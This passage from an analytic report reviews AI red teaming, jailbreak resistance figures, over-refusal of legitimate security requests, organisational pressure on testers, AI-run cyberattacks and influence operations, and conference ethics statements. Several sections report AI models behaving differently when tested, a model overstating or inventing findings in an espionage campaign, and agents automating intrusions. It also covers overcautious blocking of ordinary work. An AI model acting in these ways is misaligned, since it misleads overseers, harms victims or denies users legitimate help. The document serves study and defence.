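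Even a large group of red teamers may try a narrow range of attacks. In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, about 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Automated attackers can try a wider range, and some of OpenAI's adapt to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI scores these tests by the worst result, so when an attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

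People who do this work have been less impressed with automation. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Those interviews predate the attacker programs of late 2026. Microsoft's red team was more favourable in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Automation helped it cover more risks, but people still had to judge harm in context and think of new kinds of attack. The team also found that simple attacks often work, so an exercise that focuses on mathematically sophisticated ones can miss what real attackers do.

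Outside institutes can keep testing after a launch. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI describes the collaboration as ongoing and not tied to a single release.

### How long do safeguards hold?

By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. These attacks got the systems to answer many forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. But the time needed to find them varied greatly.

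| What the institute compared | Easier system or request | Harder system or request |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes for non-biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
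| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The widely quoted 40-fold rise in the expert time needed for a jailbreak comes from the top row. It compares only two systems, so it can't establish a general trend. In the older system, the expert only had to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, which worked on 98% of requests. The newer system required a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%. A novice would presumably take far longer than seven hours to devise such an attack, but could copy it in minutes if the expert published it.

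The other rows show that the improvement was narrow. Companies had put their best defences around biological requests, where few legitimate users need the same information. The institute also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Across the models in a public competition, ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that strong safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

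Later company figures point to further improvement, though they use a different measure. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by nearly four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. Some of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI explains in the system card that, for similar tests, attacker programs wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier models, so low scores for those models are unsurprising.

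Scale's test, also from September 2026, compared six models on the same 1,849 prompts, all written by people. A language model marked each response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two with the lowest rates stayed under 1%.

Scale sells red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that testing reveals the difference. But the gap between open-weight and closed models matches the institute's finding. The exact percentages are less informative, because Scale chose difficult prompts and a model's failure rate on ordinary requests would be much lower. Each prompt was also a single message, so the test did not measure what a patient attacker could get from a long conversation.

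Violation rate and jailbreak time measure different things. A system could refuse 99% of a fixed list of prompts and still comply with nearly all of them once an expert had spent an afternoon finding a universal jailbreak.

### What does a clean result mean?

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is

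(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 1%, a red team would see no failures in 300 attempts about 5% of the time. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians give roughly 1% as the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives approximately the same bound, in this case 3/300, or 1%.

A failure rate of 1% over a million similar requests means 10,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and 300 attempts without a failure are too few to distinguish between the two. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure, which is feasible with automated testing but not with biologists writing the requests themselves.

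Even that calculation overstates the safeguard's reliability, because it assumes that later requests resemble the tests and that outcomes are independent of each other. Adversaries break both assumptions by searching for a request that works and then reusing it. Suppose a safeguard fails on one in 10,000 phrasings of a request. Three hundred random tests would miss the weakness 97% of the time. But once somebody finds the phrasing and posts it online, the failure rate among people who copy it could be close to 100%.

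Testers' attempts aren't independent of each other, so three hundred variations on one idea may amount to little more than a single test. Majumdar and colleagues point out that most testing has been in English, and finding no problems in English gives little assurance about other languages.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly public use can exceed testing. Anthropic had the model red teamed at length before its general release in June 2026. It reported that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. The same shortcut gives 3/1,000, so this result is compatible with a rate as high as one such discovery per 330 hours of similar effort. Users of a popular model can spend many times that long trying to jailbreak it.

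Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only a known technique, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would fail against a new one.

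Red teaming that finds no problems is also weaker evidence of safety when models can tell a test from real use and behave differently. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, citing the International AI Safety Report for the claim that models now behave this way.

### The cost of refusing legitimate users

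A developer could pass nearly every red-team test by making its model refuse any request related to security. Oathout and colleagues count such refusals as failures, because most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students and defenders. Security teams, for instance, use port scanners to find open ports on their networks so that they can close them.

When malicious requests are rare, even a small error rate on legitimate requests can make an accurate classifier block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a million security requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the others. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Cutting the error rate on legitimate requests to 0.2% would lower the ratio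 to about two to one.

To detect over-refusal, Scale writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses all four is responding to the topic rather than the risk. Oathout and colleagues add that refusing to explain a port scanner protects nobody, because an attacker will ask a more permissive model. That argument works for common knowledge but is much weaker for an exploit that only the most capable closed models can write.

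Some companies try to reduce the harm when a safeguard wrongly blocks a request. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber use, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer and blogger paddo (2026), describes how this lowers performance in the next version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The cyber safeguards caused the loss, although the tasks had no cyber content.

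The fallback model gives attackers another target. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, so a team that tested only the strongest model would have missed them all.

Developers can also treat users differently. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos 5.2, while everyone can use the more restricted Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The company also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Both approaches spare most legitimate users unnecessary restrictions, but still restrict those who have no organisation behind them or whom the company has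 wrongly flagged.

### What gets in the way of good red teaming

Even well-designed red teaming can fail if the company doesn't want bad news. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with it. Eleven described red teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that started just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem means redesigning the software and delaying the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

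Fixed scopes also limited what testers could find. An outside expert testing a government chatbot was given a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would reproduce them. At a social media company, four colleagues each monitored a set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. Using a list makes a test easy to repeat, but the test can't reveal a harm that isn't on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the motive was to be the second least compliant company in its industry, so that regulators would pursue another one.

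Another manager told testers to ignore any strategy already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. UK AISI's results show that this assumption is risky, since the attack that took ten minutes relied on a publicly known weakness.

Some findings did not lead to a fix. Testers of a weather forecasting system got into its backend and found that they could pause the sensors connected to the AI. Managers ordered them to stop the attacks. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

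Red teaming also wears people down. Most of the companies gave no formal psychological support to staff who had to look at disturbing material, and more than half of participants had less than a year's experience. When testers leave, their teams lose knowledge of past attacks that a written scope can't fully replace.

These interviews can't show how common such problems are, because Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and personal contacts, and several participants tested for bias, banned words or poor performance instead of deliberate misuse. The largest American companies may also work differently. But the Financial Times' account of OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 suggests that testers outside this group also face pressure before a launch.

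#### Is red teaming done for show?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix caused no new problem. They also think the practice has become too narrow. Most AI red teams attack a finished model, whereas a military red team might challenge the plan itself. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin when someone first proposes a system, with questions about whether the problem needs AI at all and how adversaries might exploit the result. It would continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired.

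There is evidence that some red-teaming exercises lead to repairs. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or better classifiers, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). OpenAI also gave the institute non-public tools and design details, and tested its improved monitoring against universal jailbreaks the institute had found. This does not show how many reports led to no changes. Still, a company that only wanted to appear careful would have little reason to give outsiders information that helps them break its product.

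The narrow focus is also practical, because a team can repeat the same attack on two versions of a model and see whether the second is better, but it has no comparable test for a proposal. This justifies testing models, but not skipping the earlier questions. A design review might have caught the architectural flaw that the weather system's testers found too late to fix.

Another reply is that red teaming should be judged by how much harder it makes attacks. Microsoft's team holds that nobody will ever finish securing an AI system, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack require more resources than it is worth. By that standard, raising the time for a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours is progress, even though the expert succeeded both times. UK AISI adds that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay easy, widespread misuse, which gives defenders time to prepare.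 The argument holds better for amateurs than for states, which can easily pay for seven hours of expert time.

### Can outsiders check the results?

Most readers of a system card can't repeat the tests it describes. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety reverses the usual scientific standard, because its most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. A company might report that an outside red team found no weapons uplift above the company's threshold. To assess this, a reader needs the protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, but companies almost never publish them. Even Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a public technical report and independent evaluations, had important parts of its risk report redacted.

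Published numbers can also mislead when people compare them. OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 91.5%, while the two best models in Scale's test had violation rates of under 1%. The two companies used different prompts, graders and definitions of failure, so these figures do not show that OpenAI's model is worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chouldechova and others, which found that such measurement choices often explain reported differences between systems better than attack quality does. Outsiders can compare the companies' documents, as the Centre for AI Security and Safety did in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but that assesses a company's reporting, not its model.

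Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Authors would normally publish their prompts, code and scoring rules. If publishing them would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine them instead. If that was also impossible, authors could still describe the result but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. The proposal would cover only conference papers, so a company could avoid it by putting its claims in a system card.

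A company can publish much of what readers need to judge a clean red-teaming result without giving attackers much help. This includes the number of attempts, the testers' hours and access, the safeguards in place and the share of findings that the company repaired. For example, if 300 independent attempts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the company reports "no failures" without the number of attempts, there may have been only ten, for which the upper bound is 26%.

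## How well has misuse been foreseen?

Red teamers can find out whether an attack on an AI system would work, but developers also have to predict which attacks people will try and how much harm those attacks will do. Some early predictions are now old enough to check. Forecasters named most of the main kinds of misuse years in advance, but they were much worse at predicting when each would arrive and how large it would become. They also gave little attention to one of the most common kinds, sexual images made without the consent of the people shown.

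### Two sets of forecasts

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) developed its forecasts from a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. It covers only technologies that existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, so its horizon is early 2023. It describes its scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and gives no probabilities, which makes the scenarios easy to confirm and almost impossible to refute.

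The second set concerns GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's fears of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

| Forecast | Timing | Scale by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, personalised phishing (2018) | Largely automated operation documented in 2026 | Unknown |
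| Impersonation with cloned voices and faces (2018) | Reported cases from 2019 | Some very large losses, but no reliable total |
| Automated hacking (2018) | AI-enabled malware in live operations documented in 2025, over two years late | Growing, but far below the worst scenario |
| Cheap, automated disinformation (2018 and 2019) | Company reports from 2024 | Common, mostly with little reach |
| Easy interfaces that help unskilled attackers (2019) | No date given | Widespread |

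The dates show when someone documented the misuse in public, and attackers may have started earlier.

### Phishing and impersonation

Spear phishing is fraud that uses messages tailored to the victim. In 2018 it took skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken that trade-off by automating the research and writing. An attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. The security company ZeroFox had already demonstrated a system that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click on a link.

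Forecasts were right about how AI would help attackers. In one phishing case, OpenAI found that the attackers gained speed and localisation from its models rather than new offensive capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that went much further. The group's AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the hosting, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions.

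But this group chose its targets carefully. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mainly governments, embassies and defence companies, whereas the 2018 forecast was about tailored fraud on a mass scale. Such fraud may be happening too, but investigators can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or a program wrote it. Brundage and colleagues warned that investigators would struggle to distinguish AI-based attacks from human labour or simple automation.

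*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that speech synthesis would let people impersonate others, and that chatbots might eventually pose as someone in a video call. The first prediction came true quickly. In 2019 an insurer said that criminals had used a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues, roughly a year after the end of the five-year period the report considered.

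Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that apparently cloned the voices of real journalists and added the false audio to authentic video.

### Automated hacking

In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey they cite, 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within 12 months. Public evidence came more slowly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that attackers went from using AI for productivity to deploying AI-enabled malware in live operations during the year before November 2025.

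In May 2026 the same group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix yet. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid login. The criminals planned to use it on many targets, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the exploit.

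By November Google had found a server running a system called exploit_agent. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the system examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not installed them. Stolen data on the server showed that the operator had real victims.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues made an unusually specific forecast. They noticed that attackers can submit malware to a public service that tests it against more than 60 security tools, and they expected AI to use such feedback to produce variants until one escaped detection. The Russian group in Anthropic's report automated a similar process. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote and rebuilt it until nothing detected it.

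The 2018 report's most dramatic hacking scenario has no documented equivalent. In it, criminals use AI to keep supplying a piece of ransomware with new exploits, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. Up-to-date systems mostly resist the ransomware while neglected devices are infected, and this detail fits what John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, has described. He says most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and at greater scale. Some of the AI-made exploits that Google examined didn't work.

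### Disinformation

Brundage and colleagues imagined personalised messages to voters in swing districts, and so much false or distracting material that real information would be hard to find. OpenAI's first worry about GPT-2 was that it would make disinformation cheaper. Both were right that propagandists would adopt the technology, but it is much less clear whether it has made them more persuasive.

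In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group found Russian, Iranian, Chinese and Saudi operators using AI for research, writing and translation, but no breakthrough in what their campaigns could do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres and finds "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity.

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far material spreads beyond the accounts that posted it. It placed an operation built around an outlet called Focus Lens News at the low end of level two, because it found activity on several platforms but little sign that real people shared the material. In October 2026 the company rated two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, at levels four and five. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists,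 think tanks to influence Western media*, these were the first high-impact cases the company had reported.

These ratings are the best evidence so far that the forecast is coming true, but they measure the reach of a whole operation, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's output was apparently original work by local staff who didn't know who employed them. Operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, among other things. Wide reach also doesn't show that readers changed their minds.

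### What the quiet months after GPT-2 showed

During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The talk had declined by mid-May 2019, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought.

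They thought this could change. Getting consistently convincing text out of the model still took a lot of human supervision, and they expected this difficulty to encourage someone to build an easy public interface. They wrote that unskilled people could then misuse the technology, but that it was "hard to predict exactly when". ChatGPT gave the public such an interface in November 2022.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that a political hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked multiple victims. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anyone can now download frameworks such as PentAGI, which automate much of an attack. OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 was therefore accurate about that year's attackers, but a poor guide to what would happen once the tools became easier to use.

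### How companies find misuse

Much of the evidence for these later cases comes from the companies whose models people misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. Investigators then examine the activity, try to identify the person behind it and ban the accounts. Google can draw on evidence from victims as well as from users of its Gemini models, because its incident-response business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins at the affected organisations.

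The resulting numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. One attacker can hold several accounts, and the holder of a banned account may never have harmed anyone. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so they aren't a representative sample either. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had breached.

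Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes move between companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. Developers cannot see requests to open-weight models that are run privately.

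Published cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are, because careless attackers are easier to catch. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed. It attributed the zero-day exploit to AI partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. An attacker who deleted these would have left fewer clues.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish threat reports, which advertise their vigilance. Google, for example, sells security services to the organisations it warns. But the reports also reveal that criminals found the companies' products useful, so the commercial incentives don't all favour exaggeration.

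### The first AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at four to six critical decision points in each attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*.

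Critics objected that outsiders could do little to check this. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. The figure of 80% to 90% is also hard to interpret, because a program that scans thousands of addresses performs most of the steps in an attack even though the most important decision may be a person's choice of target. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes overstated or made up findings, so people had to check its results.

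Later cases make the general claim more credible. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. One criminal affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for the Russian espionage group and noted that Microsoft had described one of that group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, two months earlier.

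Google's evidence, which comes partly from other sources, supports the same conclusion. CyberInsider reports that in under six hours, a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. These reports don't verify the percentages from 2025, but they make it hard to dismiss AI-run attacks as one company's publicity.

### Sexual images without consent

People were already making sexual deepfakes, so forecasters did not have to predict them. Brundage and colleagues describe how face-swapped pornographic videos spread on Reddit in late 2017, and how Reddit and other sites tried to stop them. They discuss the videos in a chapter on political security, as an early sign that people would no longer be able to trust what they see, and the passage doesn't mention the harm to the women in the videos.

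In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues cited an app for making deepfake videos as an example of how an easy interface lets unskilled people misuse AI. That year, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. By then, the kind of harm, its usual victims and the way it spread were all public knowledge.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, and the group did not establish how many images showed real people who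 had not consented.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission did the same two weeks later. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. It then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok in February.

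The harm was foreseen, but xAI released the feature without adequate safeguards. A tester could have found the problem before launch with an ordinary photograph and a one-line request. X introduced its first restrictions within weeks of the public outcry, which suggests that the main obstacle had been unwillingness rather than technical difficulty.

Several other large companies had long blocked requests for nude pictures of real people. But planning for catastrophic risk gives companies little reason to look for this kind of harm, because its thresholds typically concern mass deaths or enormous financial losses. An image generator can stay far below those thresholds while its users humiliate people one at a time. The Singapore Consensus cites an estimate of 1.2 million children abused, and even harm on that scale might not count as a catastrophe under the Delphi study's definition.

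One defence of this narrow focus is that child-protection groups, police and social networks already deal with image abuse, whereas few people prepare for engineered pandemics. That justifies having specialists in both fields. But having specialists in image abuse doesn't help if they have no say in whether a company launches an image editor.

### Why some feared harms have not appeared

No publicly known attack has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon made with the help of AI. Nor has anyone documented the widespread AI ransomware or the decisive, personalised election campaign that the 2018 scenarios described. Safeguards may have worked, the forecasters may have overstated the threat, or investigators may have missed cases.

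The strongest evidence that safeguards work comes from Anthropic's report. All the malicious cyber activity it describes involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos, which are better at hacking but have stronger safeguards. However, the report covers only the period to August 2026, and Fable had been generally available only since June. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed their misuse of the stronger ones.

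The better explanation for the record on disinformation is that forecasters overstated the threat. Propagandists could already write plenty of text or hire people to do it. They had much more trouble getting strangers to read and believe it, which a text generator doesn't solve. The two campaigns that OpenAI rated highly relied on invented journalists and a think tank to reach a wider audience. On hacking, the forecasters seem to have been early rather than wrong, since attackers now do much of what the 2018 report described.

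Poor detection is most plausible as an explanation for activities that leave no public trace. OpenAI could rate the impact of the public side of the Focus Lens News operation but had too little evidence to judge that of the covert side. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring of forums could not rule out misuse by states. Poor detection can't explain the absence of mass deaths, because people would notice them, but failed plots or AI's role in an attack could go undetected.

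For biological weapons, a few quiet years would be likely even if the danger were serious. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 5% a year. The chance of three years without one is

0.95³ ≈ 86%

If the chance of an attack were 20% a year, the chance of three years without one would still be about 51%. Three years without an attack would therefore do little to distinguish a moderate risk from a very small one. Anthropic's report includes attempts at biological misuse that the company disrupted, so the absence of an attack doesn't mean nobody has shown interest.

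### What incident counts leave out

Incident databases are meant to give a broader view than any one company can. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases mainly from news reports and public submissions. It is useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur, but counting its entries is much less useful because one entry may cover a single fraud or millions of images. Cases that interest journalists are also more likely to appear than familiar ones such as romance scams.

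The number of recorded cases is roughly

actual cases × share that someone detects × share that someone reports

A hundred recorded cases of misuse could mean 1,000 actual ones if people detect and report 10% of them, or 200 if they detect and report half. If the count doubles the following year, misuse may have doubled, or investigators may have become twice as good at finding it.

Two independent searches can help estimate how many cases go undetected. Suppose a company's classifiers find 400 malicious accounts, and outside investigators find 100, of which 40 are also on the company's list. The classifiers have caught 40% of the accounts the investigators found. If they catch the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. But if both searches mainly catch careless attackers, their lists will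 overlap more than those of independent searches would, and the estimate will be too low.

Even a perfect count of misuse wouldn't show how many attacks a safeguard had prevented. Researchers would also need a comparison case without the safeguard. They need a similar comparison, with a case without AI, to measure AI's contribution to crime.

A company could make such a comparison by introducing a stricter filter in some randomly chosen regions a few weeks before others, then comparing complaints from victims in both groups. This could work for fraud or image abuse, which are common enough for a difference to show up within weeks, although attackers who disguise their location would blur the result. It would not work for biological weapons, where attacks are too rare to compare and deliberately leaving some regions less protected would be indefensible.

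## Do impact statements and ethics reviews make researchers consider harm?

The forecasts of 2018 and 2019 came from people who had set out to study misuse. Since 2020, AI conferences have tried to get ordinary researchers to consider possible harms too, by requiring them to discuss these when they submit a paper. Many more researchers now write something about harm, but it is much less clear whether they also change their research, because most studies have examined only what they wrote.

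### How the requirements work

In 2020, NeurIPS began to require impact statements covering good and bad effects. The statements did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the rules on rejection were confusing. One official page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while another allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

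In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question was whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society, but omitting this discussion was not a reason for rejection. Any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, which was raised by one page. NeurIPS also made clear that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds.

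The main conferences now have different rules. The ACL conferences in the table are run by the Association for Computational Linguistics and cover natural language processing.

| Conference | What authors must provide | Least effort that complies |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist, with a question on whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society | Answering "no" with a short reason |
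| ICML | An impact statement in the paper | Copying a stock sentence, if the effects are well established |
| ACL conferences | A 23-question checklist, including "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" | Answering "not applicable" with no reason |

ICML lets authors write that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". It warns them that ethics reviewers will see this sentence if somebody flags the paper. Those reviewers only advise, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

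Besides completing a checklist, researchers should follow the Code of Ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook. Under the code, they should consider foreseeable misuse that could injure or kill people, report whether their approach could help with fraud, harassment or impersonation, and release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for violations of the code. Since 2026, it has also required new datasets to come with structured information on responsible use. But ethics reviewers have little time for each paper. In 2026, NeurIPS asked them to review up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July.

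### What researchers wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020. In about 10% of papers, researchers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. The average statement was 169 words long.

Authors wrote about benefits more often than harms. Positive terms appeared in 90% of the statements and negative terms in 80%. The 80% is only a rough guide to how many discussed harm, because it includes passing mentions. Misuse got less attention than other problems. "Privacy" appeared 403 times and "malicious" 113 times, so at most 6% of statements used "malicious", although others may have described misuse in different terms.

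Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that the most common themes were efficiency (30%), bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as fake news. Some authors listed only technical benefits, and others left misuse to a closing caveat. One team argued that its method was unlikely to help people who wanted to misuse it because it only improved on technology that anyone could already use. But small improvements can still accumulate, as the voice-cloning example showed.

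A few teams did much more. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, with a detailed discussion of misuse, and the paper also credited the people who had analysed threats. But Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, the vast majority of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues think most authors wrote theirs near the end of a project, partly because much of the work was well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement. Both teams analysed text, so neither could tell whether anyone had changed a project.

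When the statement became optional in 2021, far fewer authors wrote one. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found statements in 32.9% of papers. Statements were counted differently in the two years, but that probably doesn't explain a fall from about 90%.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021 and found that 14% mentioned malicious users. If the sample is representative, only about one in twenty accepted papers had a statement that mentioned deliberate misuse (14% of 32.9%). Most of the examples were familiar, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance.

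Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce harm, and 2.2%, or five statements, described one that the authors had carried out. Those five are the closest this part of the study comes to measuring changed research, but they are weak evidence because the authors may have had other reasons for the change. One team, worried about the environmental impact of training large models, cited an approximation that greatly reduced the computation its method needed. That reduction would have made the method more attractive even without an ethics requirement.

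### What ethics reviewers changed

An ethics review involves another person, who can object to an evasive answer. At NeurIPS 2021, an ordinary reviewer could flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers then commented, and the authors could reply. The area chair, who oversees a group of papers, then weighed all the reviews. Liu and colleagues studied the 96 public ethics reviews of 50 papers.

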